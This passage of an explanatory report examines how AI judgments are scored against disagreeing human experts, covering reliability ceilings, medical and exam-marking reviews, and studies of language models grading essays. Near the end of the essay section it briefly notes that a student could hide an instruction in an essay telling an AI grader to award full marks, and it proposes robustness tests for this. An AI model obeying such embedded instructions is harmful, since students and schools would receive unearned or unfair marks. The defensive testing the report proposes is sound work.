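The formulas treat a bias that all raters share as part of the truth, because they define the true score as an average over those same raters. In the earlier example, every examiner rewards length, and quality, the length bonus and individual scatter each have a variance of 1. Two examiners correlate at 0.667, the mean of their scores has an apparent reliability of 0.80, and the formula gives a ceiling of 0.894. An AI can reach that ceiling by rewarding length as the examiners do. An AI that judged quality perfectly and ignored length would correlate with the examiners' mean score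 at only 0.632. This is below both the human-like level of 0.730 and the 0.667 correlation between examiners, so an evaluator would conclude that the AI was worse than a human grader.

Raters can also share errors that no AI could learn from the essay, for example because the second rater saw the first rater's score. Suppose true scores and each rater's errors have a variance of 1, as in the original example, but the raters' errors correlate at 0.5. The raters' scores then correlate at 0.75, and the formula gives a ceiling of 0.926. But averaging removes less of the error than the formula assumes. The mean's actual reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.75) = 0.571, so a perfect AI would reach only 0.756.

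The scores would not distinguish this dataset from one with independent raters and a genuine ceiling of 0.926. ASAP's averages are almost the same, at 0.754 and 0.926. There is no sign that ASAP's raters influenced one another, but the formula could not have detected it if they had. Uto acknowledges that shared biases could make the actual ceiling lower than the calculated one.

Experts may make the same mistakes on cases that are misleading for everyone. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) showed six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, 190 images of skin lesions that five neural networks had all misclassified. The dermatologists' agreement with the dataset's labels, measured by kappa, was 0.08 on these images, compared with 0.61 on 80 images that the networks had all classified correctly. They agreed more with one another on the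 difficult images, with a kappa of 0.275. Independent mistakes would not produce that pattern, so either the dermatologists were making some of the same mistakes or some of the labels were wrong.

### Ceilings for categories

Diagnoses and legal rulings are categories, so they can't be averaged, and the highest possible score depends on which human answer the evaluator uses as the reference. Suppose 60% of radiologists would say that a particular chest X-ray shows an enlarged heart. If the reference is one randomly chosen radiologist, an AI does best by answering yes, which is right 60% of the time. The same answer is right about 68% of the time against the majority of a random panel of five, and always right against the majority of a very large panel.

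*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) examines the first of these ceilings using the Reddit emotion tags that Kucharski discusses. In principle, the ceiling is simply the average share of annotators who chose the most popular label for each comment. But with only about three annotators per comment, the shares are unreliable. If opinion is split 60 to 40, three annotators will still be unanimous 28% of the time. Inoshita's estimate of the lowest possible error rate ran from 26% to 39% depending on the statistical method, so a typical classifier could appear to have plenty of room to improve or to be at the limit already. The only conclusion that held up under Inoshita's checks was that at least a third of the classifier's error was unavoidable. When an AI appears to beat the ceiling, Inoshita treats it as a warning that the ceiling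 is too low, the test answers have leaked, or the scoring rules don't match.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates what an expert would score by modeling each case as a biased coin toss, in which the expert gives the majority answer with a probability equal to the share of experts who hold it. If that share is 60% on every case, the expert's *expected accuracy* is 60%, and the chance of getting at least 80 out of 100 cases right is about 1 in 60,000. If the share is 90%, the chance is 99%. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions has an expected accuracy of 50% at either level of agreement, so a test full of contested cases barely separates experts from guessers.

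Researchers checked this on 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. Five radiologists supplied the reference answers for nine findings, and three other radiologists and several AI models took the test. The three radiologists averaged 95% accuracy where the five were unanimous and 63% where the five had split three to two, close to the expected 60%.

Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend *stratifying* results, or reporting them separately for each level of expert agreement. In judging whether an X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, the radiologists scored 98% on the unanimous cases and Gemini 3 (since superseded) scored 72%. On the cases that split three to two, the radiologists scored 67% and Gemini 3 scored 62%, so the gap shrank from 26 points to 5.

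The example of a misleading overall score is less well supported. It uses F1 for enlarged hearts, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases that the reader finds. The radiologists and Gemini 3 appeared nearly tied overall, with F1 scores of 0.68 and 0.66, but on the 162 unanimous cases the radiologists scored 0.70 and Gemini 3 scored 0.35. However, only about six of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, and accuracy differed much less, at 98% for the radiologists and 91% for Gemini 3.

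The expected accuracy applies to a classifier that answers like a randomly chosen expert, which makes it the counterpart of Uto's human-like level. Elangovan and colleagues go too far when they also say that it applies to any classifier, human or machine. An AI that has learned which answer most experts favour can do better. In the example of the enlarged heart, such an AI would match a five-person majority 68% of the time, compared with 54% for a single radiologist.

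Their advice doesn't depend on that claim. They advise against drawing conclusions from an overall score alone when experts score below about 80% on yes-or-no questions. They ask evaluators to report the number of experts, the number of cases and the share of positive cases at each level of agreement. Evaluators who follow this advice should still look at the contested cases, since those are often the ones people want an expert for.

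### A reference standard made of probabilities

An evaluator can also keep the experts' uncertainty in the reference standard instead of choosing one answer. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) does this for photographs of skin problems with 419 possible diagnoses. Each dermatologist had given a ranked list of candidates. Earlier researchers had combined the lists with a fixed formula and scored AI models against the highest-ranked diagnosis. Stutz and colleagues instead used the lists to generate 1,000 plausible versions of the reference standard, each giving every diagnosis a probability. Their *uncertainty-adjusted accuracy* is a model's average score over all the versions.

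For one photograph, five of six dermatologists listed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, but several ranked a harmless growth of blood vessels above it or level with it. The two diagnoses sometimes swapped places at the top across the generated versions. One AI model included only the harmless growth in its three suggestions and scored 0.70 or 0.52, depending on the statistical method. Another model included both diagnoses and scored 1.00 or 0.99. Both models would have been fully correct if the answer key had listed only the harmless growth.

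In at least a quarter of the cases, the top diagnosis was substantially uncertain. A model's accuracy could differ by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable versions of the standard, enough to change which of two similar models looks better. Models usually scored higher against a single top diagnosis than under the adjusted method.

However, users of the method must choose how far to trust the dermatologists, because the data don't determine this. Stutz and colleagues reported results for a range of trust levels. The method also doesn't explain why the dermatologists disagreed. Two dermatologists who reviewed some of the most uncertain cases attributed only a little of the disagreement to mistakes and most of it to missing information or inconclusive photographs, problems that more experts would not have solved.

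### Scoring an AI against the spread among experts

Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, drop the single reference answer altogether. In its simplest form, their measure is a ratio:

relative score = average agreement between the AI and each expert / average agreement between pairs of experts

A value above 1 means that, on average, the AI is closer to the experts than they are to one another. Seven physicians and eight language models read 360 conversations between a patient and a doctor and gave three diagnoses for each. On the first diagnosis, DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.15, GPT-4o 1.13 and Llama-405B 0.88. When the researchers counted any match among the three diagnoses, the scores were 1.16, 1.13 and 0.92.

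Kopanichuk and colleagues also define an "optimistic" version, which divides the AI's agreement with its closest expert by the agreement between the two experts who agree least. This version is very lenient, and all eight models passed it on the first diagnosis. A setting called hardness lets an evaluator choose any point between the two versions.

The ratio makes it easier to compare models when the choice of expert would change the absolute scores. Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar measure for medical images in *Discrepancy Ratio*, and concluded that their models exceeded even the best human experts in their data. But a ratio above 1 is not enough to show that. In the worked example for essays, a perfect model would correlate with each rater at 0.71 while the raters correlated with each other at 0.50, a ratio of 1.41. A model well short of perfect would still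 score above 1 if it were less noisy than one rater. The ratio also doesn't show the level of agreement, since 23% divided by 20% and 92% divided by 80% both give 1.15. And a single eccentric expert can inflate every model's ratio by lowering the average agreement between experts.

The scores also depend on a program that decides whether two differently worded diagnoses mean the same thing. It was right on 98% of test pairs, but about 9% of the matches it reported were wrong. Kopanichuk and colleagues include pelvic inflammatory disease and interstitial cystitis among their examples of a match, although these are different conditions.

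In half the conversations, a medical expert played the patient and knew which disease to act out. The researchers could have checked whether the models with the highest ratios also named that disease most often, but the ratios compare the models only with the seven physicians.

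## How do professions check one another's judgments?

Someone reviewing a colleague's work can ask "What would I have decided?" or "Could a competent colleague have decided this?" AI evaluations usually use the first question, because they compare the AI's answer with an expert's own. The professions use both; Ofqual's rule against replacing one reasonable mark with another, for example, is based on the second.

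### Appraisal review

A lender that doubts an appraisal can hire a second appraiser to review it. Standards 3 and 4 of The Appraisal Foundation's *USPAP 2020-2021 Edition* (2021) cover, respectively, how the reviewer forms and communicates an opinion of the report's quality. The reviewer agrees with the lender on how much to check, then judges whether the report is complete, accurate and reasonable, giving reasons for any disagreement. The reviewer can't fault the report for leaving out information the first appraiser could not have had, such as a sale that closed a week after the report was finished.

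Suppose the reviewer finds that the appraiser of the $412,000 house had no evidence for the amount added for a second bathroom. That is a flaw in the report, but the house may still be worth $412,000. *USPAP Requirements of Appraisal Review Practice (Part 2)* (2022) explains that a review by definition excludes the reviewer's own opinion of value. A lender can also ask for that opinion, but then the reviewer is carrying out an appraisal as well as a review and must follow the relevant appraisal standards. Even agreeing with the $412,000 counts as an appraisal, because it commits the reviewer to a value.

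The Appraisal Institute, a professional body, says a review has to give a client an opinion about the quality of an appraisal. This excludes simpler checks, such as whether each comparable sale is less than six months old, and feedback that goes only to the appraiser. The client decides what to do about any errors, and can ask for corrections, order another appraisal or refuse to rely on the first.

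### Coding audits

In a routine hospital audit, a second coder checks the first coder's work against the patient's record, looking for codes that are missing or that the record doesn't support. The hospital then corrects the bill.

The audits with the most money at stake concern Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run publicly funded health plans, mainly for older Americans. The government pays an insurer more for members with serious diagnoses. In a Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) audit, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) selects a sample of members, and the insurer sends medical records for the diagnoses it was paid for. Coders check whether the records support each diagnosis, and CMS treats payment for an unsupported one as an overpayment.

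CMS can also *extrapolate*, or apply the sample's error rate to the whole plan. In an invented example, CMS samples 200 of a plan's 50,000 members, so each sampled member represents 250. If an auditor rejects one diagnosis worth $3,000, the insurer could owe $750,000, even if the rejection came from a policy difference between two coders over an unclear note.

Insurers object mainly to the reference standard. The government calculates its payment rates from diagnosis codes in traditional Medicare, some of which are also unsupported. Insurers argue that they should repay only for errors above that background level. In a 2023 rule, CMS refused this allowance, known as the fee-for-service adjuster, and provided for extrapolating audit results starting with the 2018 payment year. CMS began auditing 60 contracts for that year in November 2024, according to Groom Law Group's *Court rules that CMS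 cannot extrapolate Medicare Advantage risk adjustment audit results*.

The insurer Humana sued, and in September 2025 a federal court struck down the 2023 rule and returned the matter to CMS, as Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS’s 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits* reports. The government appealed that November. Georgetown Law's case page, *Humana Inc. et al. v. Kennedy et al*, lists briefs up to May 2026 but no ruling. On November 16, 2026, CMS proposed new changes to the audits, which it expects to recover about $9 billion per payment year on average (EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026)). The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

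The health department's inspector general runs separate audits. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* that two of them found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years.

### Checks on exam marking

England's exam boards check examiners while marking is under way. For on-screen marking, most boards use *seeding*. Senior examiners agree marks for some real answers and mix those answers into each examiner's work without identifying them. Seeds typically make up about 5% of the answers an examiner marks, according to Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016). If the examiner's marks are too far from the agreed ones, the board can stop the examiner, provide retraining and recheck earlier work. For marking on paper, examiners send samples to a more senior colleague, according to Ofqual's *How GCSE and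 A Level marking works* (2026).

In *moderation*, an exam board checks a sample of the coursework that each school's teachers have marked, and adjusts the school's marks if the teachers were too strict or too generous. This corrects only for differences in overall strictness (level noise). In *double marking*, two examiners mark the same work independently and the board combines their marks, as Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) explains.

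After the results come out, a school can ask for a review. The reviewer sees the original marks and comments, and follows steps set out in Ofqual's *GCE Qualification Level Guidance*:

1. Correct any administrative error, such as an unmarked answer.
2. If the question has only right and wrong marks, check that the examiner gave the right one.
3. If the question calls for academic judgment, first correct any error that did not involve judgment. Then ask whether the examiner used judgment unreasonably, and if so, re-mark only as far as necessary to remove the effect.

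Unreasonable judgment includes marking far more strictly than a trained examiner should, or giving marks with no apparent rationale. The reviewer starts from the challenged mark and does not consider whether the school's preferred mark would be better. A correction can raise or lower the mark. If the board finds an error that may have affected other students, it must investigate their results too.

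Ofqual does not generally expect reviewers to deal with a faulty mark scheme, which the exam board must fix separately. Reviewers can therefore catch an examiner who departs from the convention, but a review is a poor way to discover that the convention is wrong.

Ofqual tightened these rules in 2016. In 2014, more than 80% of mark changes had been within the range of variation that boards accept between examiners, which suggested that reviewers were often replacing one legitimate mark with another. Ofqual's *Distinguishing between marking errors and differences of opinion* (2017) examined a sample of changed marks and found that reviewers had followed the new rules in a clear majority of cases. In a small number of cases, they had changed a mark when the original contained no error.

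### Appeals in court

An American appeal court works from the trial record, the lower court's decision and written arguments, and normally hears no new witnesses. How much it defers to the trial judge depends on what it is reviewing.

An appeals court decides questions of law afresh, which lawyers call *de novo* review. The meaning of "landscaping" in James Snell's insurance policy was such a question, so the appeal judges did not have to defer to the trial judge's reading.

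A US appeal court reviews a trial judge's findings of fact for *clear error*. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the appeal court must leave a plausible finding in place even if it would have weighed the evidence differently. The trial judge heard the witnesses and so was in a better position to find the facts.

An appeal court reviews some decisions, such as whether to admit an expert's testimony, for *abuse of discretion*. The trial judge has a range of acceptable choices, and the appeal court intervenes only if the judge went outside that range or applied the wrong legal rule.

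If the appeals court finds an error that matters, it can reverse the decision or send the case back. It can also uphold a result without accepting the reasons for it, as it did in Snell's case. It would therefore be a mistake to label the trial court's reading of "landscaping" as correct in a dataset because the ruling survived appeal.

### Two questions and two scores

The courts' categories help to sort the other professions' procedures.

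| Procedure | The reviewer's question | Closest court standard |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisal review, quality only | Is the report complete, accurate and reasonable? | Abuse of discretion, for matters of judgment |
| Appraisal review with a value | What is the house worth? | Fresh decision |
| RADV audit | Does the record support the diagnosis? | Fresh decision |
| Seeding | Is the mark close enough to the senior examiners' mark? | Fresh decision, with some tolerance |
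| Review of an essay mark | Could an examiner reasonably have given this mark? | Abuse of discretion |

In the study by Morin and colleagues, examiners disagreed about whether to penalise incorrect features in an answer about fungal cells. Suppose an AI gives that answer 1 mark and the reviewer would have given 2. The AI is wrong if it has to match the reviewer, but right if it only has to give a mark that an examiner could reasonably have given, as some did.

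The choice of question can change which AI scores best over a whole test. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer marks 100 answers without seeing any other marks, then judges whether each AI's mark is defensible.

| | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|
| Same mark as the reviewer | 60 | 72 |
| Different but defensible | 35 | 10 |
| Indefensible | 5 | 18 |
| Score for matching the reviewer | 60% | 72% |
| Score for defensible marks | 95% | 82% |

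B reproduces this reviewer's marks better than A does, but it gives more than three times as many indefensible marks. A is the better choice if the aim is to avoid marks that a student could successfully challenge.

The second question is lenient, though. An AI that always gave the lowest defensible mark would score 100% and still treat students harshly. An AI that was generous to some students and strict with others would also score 100%, as long as it stayed within the acceptable range. Exam boards need seeding and moderation partly because reviewing marks one at a time would miss these patterns. An evaluator should report both scores, except where the convention allows only one answer. For example, a coder has no discretion over how to code "probable pneumonia" for a hospital inpatient.

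### How the first judgment influences the reviewer

Experiments before Morin and colleagues' also found that an earlier mark anchors reviewers. Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) summarises several of them. In 1979, Murphy sent senior examiners 100 scripts with the original marks and comments, and 100 clean ones. Their marks differed from the originals by an average of 2.74 when the originals were visible and 5.51 when they were not. The correlation with the original marks was 0.94 in the first case and 0.87 in the second. In Vidal Rodeiro's 2007 study of English and classical Greek papers, the average difference was 0.67 with the marks visible, and 1.97 or 2.16 without them, depending on the examiners' seniority.

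Two other studies found that senior examiners overestimated their juniors' accuracy when they could see the juniors' marks while checking the work. An expert who sees an AI's answer before judging whether it is right could easily make the same mistake. The same effect appeared outside exams in a 1987 experiment by Northcraft and Neale, where estate agents valued the same house more highly when its asking price was higher.

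Reviewers who stay close to the first mark can make the final mark more accurate. In a 2015 study, Ofqual had 32 senior examiners apply different review methods to 280 scripts from three exams. It estimated each script's true score by averaging several examiners' blind marks, and 74% of the original marks were within two marks of this estimate. In the most accurate review method, two examiners independently marked a clean copy and then discussed their differences, which brought 86% within two marks. The ordinary review, in which the examiner could see the original mark, came second, ahead of a single blind re-mark.

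Ordinary review may have done better than blind re-marking because it combines two people's opinions, which cancels some of their error, while a blind re-mark replaces one person's error with another's. The blind re-marks did worse even though Ofqual used them to calculate the true scores, which gave them an advantage. The two-examiner method started from the same blind marks and had the same advantage, so its lead over ordinary review may be exaggerated.

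Reviewers should not see the first judgment when the purpose is to measure agreement or test an AI, but seeing it may help them give an individual student a more accurate mark.

Ofqual also tested a rule that kept the original mark unless the reviewer's mark differed by more than a fixed amount. A tolerance of three marks gave less accurate results than a tolerance of two, probably because the rule discarded real corrections along with differences of opinion. AI evaluators who count any score within one point as correct face a similar problem, because a small difference can still be a mistake.

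### Settling disagreements

When experts disagree, an evaluator can take a majority vote, ask a senior expert to decide, or have the experts discuss the case until they agree. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared voting with discussion while developers were training neural networks to detect diabetic eye disease. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 photographs on a five-step scale, then discussed every one they had disagreed on.

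The consensus differed from the majority vote on 113 photographs, and was more severe on 97 of them. The final standard contained 210 cases of moderate or worse disease. Individual specialists had found between 74% and 82% of these, and the majority vote had found 88%. The majority had graded most of the 25 missed cases as completely free of disease.

Discussion helped partly because one specialist could point to something the others had overlooked. When Krause and colleagues compared the consensus with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, the most common reason for a difference was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. A specialist who is alone in spotting one would be outvoted, but can persuade the others in a discussion. The specialists also agreed on more precise boundaries between grades. These new rules settled differences in policy rather than correcting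 oversights, and another panel might have chosen different ones.

The choice of method also affected the score of an earlier AI model, which was 0.952 against the majority vote and 0.942 against the consensus, on a scale where 1 means the model always ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one. The improved model scored 0.986 against both. These results can't establish that the consensus was closer to the truth, because Krause and colleagues had no independent test of the disease and judged the specialists' first grades against the specialists' own final decisions.

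They described the senior tie-breaker but did not test it. To compare it with voting, suppose experts are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and make independent errors. A majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. Two experts with an equally able tie-breaker do just as well, and they need the third expert on only 32% of cases. If the tie-breaker is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy rises to 92.8%. But a tie-breaker never sees the cases where the first two experts made the same mistake. Seniority can also carry too much weight, and Ofqual warns exam boards not to accept a senior examiner's report uncritically when someone else is responsible for the decision.

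The main objection to discussion is that it can produce conformity. A hesitant expert may give way to a confident one, and the panel then records one person's opinion as a consensus. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer, and they repeated that answer about a third of the time.

Defenders of discussion reply that experts can record their own judgments first and change them only when someone points to evidence or a rule. The retina specialists did record their grades first. They then overturned the majority's grade on 113 photographs, which pressure to follow the majority cannot explain but pressure from one persuasive specialist could. One specialist's original grades agreed more closely with the final consensus (QWK 0.91) than the other two specialists' grades did (0.82 and 0.80). That specialist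 may have seen more in the photographs or may have argued more forcefully. Having a second panel discuss the same photographs would help distinguish these explanations, and Krause and colleagues recommend such comparisons.

Appeal judges discuss a case and then vote, and a judge who still disagrees can publish a dissent. An expert panel for an AI test could similarly record a case as unresolved. This would be more accurate than forcing a consensus when the convention permits more than one answer.

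## How well does AI grade essays, and against which graders?

In published studies, agreement between language models and human essay graders ranges from none to almost perfect. The studies used different models, prompts and human graders.

### How graders learn what a 4 looks like

A rubric phrase such as "effective use of detail" doesn't specify how much detail is effective. Test developers therefore add *anchor essays*, which are real student essays whose scores senior graders have agreed on. New raters study the anchors, then practise on other essays with agreed scores and discuss any differences with a trainer. English exam boards call this standardisation. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Joanna Williamson (2026) cites evidence that markers compare work with an internalised sense of each level as well as with the written criteria.

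The anchors are as much a part of the convention as the rubric. If a board chose weaker anchors for a score of 4 without changing the rubric, more students would get a 4, and the raters might agree with one another as well as before. An AI that has only the rubric is missing the part of the convention set by the anchors.

### How consistently examiners apply the convention

Ofqual used 16.4 million marks, mostly from the seeding checks in England's 2017 summer exams, to estimate how often students receive the grade that senior examiners would have given. For each question, it measured how far other examiners' marks differed from the senior examiners' mark, which exam boards call "definitive". It then combined these differences across a whole qualification and calculated how often they would change a student's grade.

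The probability of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 96% for a mathematics qualification to 52% for one in English language and literature. In every qualification, more than 95% of students would receive the definitive grade or one next to it. *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, from the higher education think tank HEPI, gives probabilities of about 74% for economics and about 56% for history.

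These probabilities depend on how wide the grades are as well as on how consistently examiners mark. Suppose the error in a student's total mark has a standard deviation of four marks, and students are spread evenly across each grade. If the grade boundaries are 10 marks apart, about 68% of students get the definitive grade. If they are 20 marks apart, about 84% do, even though the examiners are no more consistent.

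HEPI calls the other grades wrong, which is fair only if the senior examiner's mark is the only correct one. Exam boards record one mark as definitive even when others would be legitimate, so, as Ofqual points out, the chance of receiving a legitimate grade is higher than these figures suggest. But a student who loses a university place because a stricter examiner marked the paper is still unlucky, even if that examiner's mark was legitimate.

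In *Exam marking consistency*, Sherwood complains that Ofqual has published these figures by subject only once. In 2024, exam boards changed 23% of the grades that schools challenged. Schools choose which grades to challenge, so this percentage can't be applied to unchallenged grades.

### The acceptance thresholds of 2012

Developers still judge essay-scoring systems by thresholds from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012) by Williamson, Xi and Breyer, who all worked at ETS, the American organisation behind the TOEFL and GRE tests. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues summarise the thresholds in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (2023).

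| Threshold | What it guards against | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| QWK of at least 0.70 with human scores | AI scores that have little to do with the human ones | Agreement that comes from a shared bias |
| QWK less than 0.10 below that of two human raters | An AI that is clearly worse than a second rater | Poor agreement between the humans, which makes the test easier |
| Mean score within 0.15 standard deviations of the human mean | An AI that is too strict or too lenient overall | Errors in opposite directions that cancel out |

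The figure of 0.70 is used because a correlation of 0.70, squared, is 0.49, which means the AI's scores account for about half the variance in the human scores. Half is an arbitrary standard for essays, and it can be impossible to reach when the human scores are noisy. On the ELLIPSE essays, for example, Uto's human-like level was only 0.577.

The 0.10 limit has the opposite weakness. If the QWK between two raters is only 0.50, an AI with a QWK of 0.41 passes. An AI that scored half the students far too low and the other half equally far too high would meet the limit on the mean difference.

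Casabianca and colleagues explore an alternative called the *proportional reduction in mean-squared error* (PRMSE):

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared gap between AI score and true score) / (variance of true scores)

The true score is again the average over all possible raters. A PRMSE of 1 means the AI predicts the true score perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving every essay the average score. Unlike QWK, PRMSE doesn't fall just because the raters are noisy, but estimating it requires some essays that two people have scored.

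In one reported example, the AI had a QWK of 0.86 and almost no mean difference on a test question, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. If both figures came from the same essays and the raters' errors were independent of the AI's scores, a QWK of 0.86 would guarantee a PRMSE above 0.4. The figures may come from different samples, so the example is weak evidence that bad systems can pass the older thresholds.

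Williamson, Xi and Breyer intended agreement to be one of several tests. Their framework also includes checking how the scores relate to other measures of the same ability and how they affect different groups of students.

### Sixty-five studies of language model graders

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 across 38 of the studies, with most values above 0.30 but many below 0.70. Correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 across another 22 studies.

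They didn't calculate an average because the studies reported their results too differently. Some gave QWK and others gave correlations, which ignore any constant difference in strictness. Some reported a range across many prompts and models, while others reported only the best result. In one study, QWK ran from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the essays. If that study had reported only its best result, it would have counted as 0.59 in an average.

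Agreement tended to be higher on standard public datasets than on smaller collections of classroom writing, perhaps because trained raters are easier to match than classroom teachers. The models may also have seen some of the public essays, with their scores, during training. Li and colleagues reported this pattern but did not test either explanation.

The synthesis is also an outdated guide to what AI can do, because 32 of its 65 studies used GPT-4 and 22 used GPT-3.5, both long since superseded. Only three studies looked at elementary school children, and 53 used essays in English.

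### Harsh grammar scores and explained examples

*Holistic* scoring gives an essay one overall score, while *analytic* scoring gives separate scores for traits such as grammar and organisation. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared the two on nearly 40,000 essays, using five models that anyone can download. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a QWK of 0.60 on holistic scores for American school essays when its prompt included the full rubric. Its best average across the six traits of the ELLIPSE essays was 0.32.

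Its grammar scores on ELLIPSE averaged 1.04 points below the human scores on a five-point scale, and the QWK between the two was only 0.20. Much of this disagreement comes from the constant harshness. The published means and spreads imply that adding 1.04 points to every grammar score would raise the QWK to about 0.49, which is much closer to Uto's level for a typical human rater but still somewhat below it.

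The models' harshness could reflect a different grading policy. Kucia and colleagues suggest that the models may have held these English learners to a native speaker's standard because the prompts left out information about the students. Adding the full rubric hardly reduced the harshness, and grammar scores were still 0.95 points too low. It also lowered average agreement across the six traits from 0.32 to 0.24, although it had improved the holistic scores. None of the prompts included anchor essays.

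Xiong, Tang and colleagues did test anchors in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026). They asked another downloadable model, GPT-OSS-120B, to score 500 stories from each of three American school grades on a scale from 0 to 4. All the prompts contained the rubric. In the structured prompts, they also defined the skill, described what counted as evidence of it, and asked for a reason for each score. When they included anchors in a structured prompt, they explained why each one had earned its score.

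| QWK with the final human scores | Grade 6 | Grade 7 | Grade 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Simple prompt, reasoning step by step | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Simple prompt with scored examples | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Structured prompt | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Structured prompt with explained examples | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Two human raters with each other | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

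Examples alone and structure alone each raised the QWK by about 0.07. Together they raised it by 0.19 to 0.25, more than the sum of the two. The explanations are a plausible reason for the extra gain, because only the combined prompt had them and they resemble what a trainer tells new raters. But Xiong and colleagues did not test the explanations separately.

The best prompt passed the 0.70 threshold in all three grades. It failed the comparison with human raters in grade 6, where it fell short by 0.15, and barely passed in grade 7. The models in both studies also avoided extreme scores. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-OSS-120B gave about 59% of the stories a 2, compared with 20% for the human raters.

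Neither study included the leading models of 2026, so it is uncertain how well those models grade. Even a single model's performance depends heavily on the task. GPT-OSS-120B's QWK was 0.07 in one of the tests by Kucia and colleagues and 0.89 in the best result from Xiong and colleagues.

### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Joanna Williamson lists four claims that a developer might make about an AI's scores: that they predict human scores, complement them, replicate the way humans score, or improve on it. Agreement with human scores supports only the first claim by itself. In England, exam boards can't use AI as the sole marker of a regulated qualification, but they may use it to check human marking.

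A system can predict scores without assessing what the raters assess. Project Essay Grade, which dates from 1966, used features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Word count is still a strong predictor, and it correlated at 0.71 with the human scores in the American school essays that Kucia and colleagues used. A program that only counted words and rescaled the counts to the human mean and spread would have a QWK of about 0.71 before rounding, which is above the 0.70 threshold and higher than Llama 3.1 70B's QWK.

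The human scores' correlation of 0.71 with essay length doesn't prove that the raters rewarded length for its own sake, because students with more to say also write more. Llama's scores correlated with length at only 0.47, and Kucia and colleagues infer that the model kept more closely to the rubric's content criteria. But adding random noise to the human scores would give almost the same result. Llama's scores correlated with the human scores at about 0.6, so if the rest were noise, their correlation with length would be about 0.6 × 0.71, or 0.43. On the ELLIPSE essays, the model's scores correlated more strongly with length than the human scores did, at 0.33 against 0.18.

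To separate length from quality, an evaluator has to change one without the other, for example by padding an essay with repetition and scoring it again. Les Perelman, a writing instructor at MIT, went further in 2014, when he and a group of students built the BABEL generator, which turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of long words. A commercial scoring system gave one of its essays 5.4 out of 6. ETS researchers later developed a filter to catch BABEL essays.

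Perelman's *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024) also disputes a widely reported 2012 study that found automated scoring as accurate as human scoring. Perelman objects that the study never defined the writing ability it was supposed to measure, and that half of its samples were one-paragraph answers rather than essays.

Current language models should resist BABEL better than older systems did, since they can usually detect when a passage makes no sense. High agreement on genuine essays can't confirm this, because genuine essays are rarely nonsense. Unlike the older systems, language models are also vulnerable to a student hiding an instruction in the essay to award full marks. A proper test would alter real essays by adding padding, shuffling the sentences, swapping in BABEL paragraphs or inserting such an instruction, then check whether the AI's scores changed as a careful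 reader's would.

Students may also write differently once they know that a machine is grading them. Joanna Williamson notes the concern that they will concentrate on whatever the system can measure. A system that did well on essays written for human readers could then do worse once it is in use.

### When scores differ between groups of students

An AI can match human raters' average score overall and still differ from them on one group of students. In 2012, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali of ETS reported that its e-rater system gave essays from mainland China higher average scores than human raters did. This alone doesn't show which scores were biased. E-rater may have given too much credit for features such as length, or the raters may have been unfair to those students. ETS lists stereotyping among known human rater errors, along with the *halo effect*, in which one feature of an essay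 influences the rater's view of the rest.

Joanna Williamson recommends a check by Johnson and Zhang that first calculates the average gap between AI and human scores for each group, then compares students from different groups who have the same true score. Using a single rater's score instead of the true score can make an unbiased AI look biased. Suppose group A's true scores average 4, group B's average 3, and half the variance in a rater's scores within each group is error. Among essays that the rater scored at 3.5, the true scores average 3.75 in group A and 3.25 in group B. An AI that predicted every true score perfectly would therefore score group B's essays half a point lower on average than group A's, even though the rater gave them all the same score.

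This check can't detect bias in the human raters, because the true score is an average of their judgments, but experiments can. An evaluator could give raters the same essay under different students' names. If their scores change with the name, the raters are biased. The evaluator could also correct the grammar in a set of essays without changing the ideas, then have the AI score the development of ideas again. If the rubric excludes grammar from that trait and the AI's scores rise, the AI is misapplying the rubric.

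If the rubric doesn't say how much grammar should count, the experiment can show that the AI penalises errors more than the raters do, but not which of them is right. The exam board has to settle that by deciding what the test should measure, and its decision will affect some groups of students more than others.

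## How well does AI code diagnoses, and whose coding style is it scored on?

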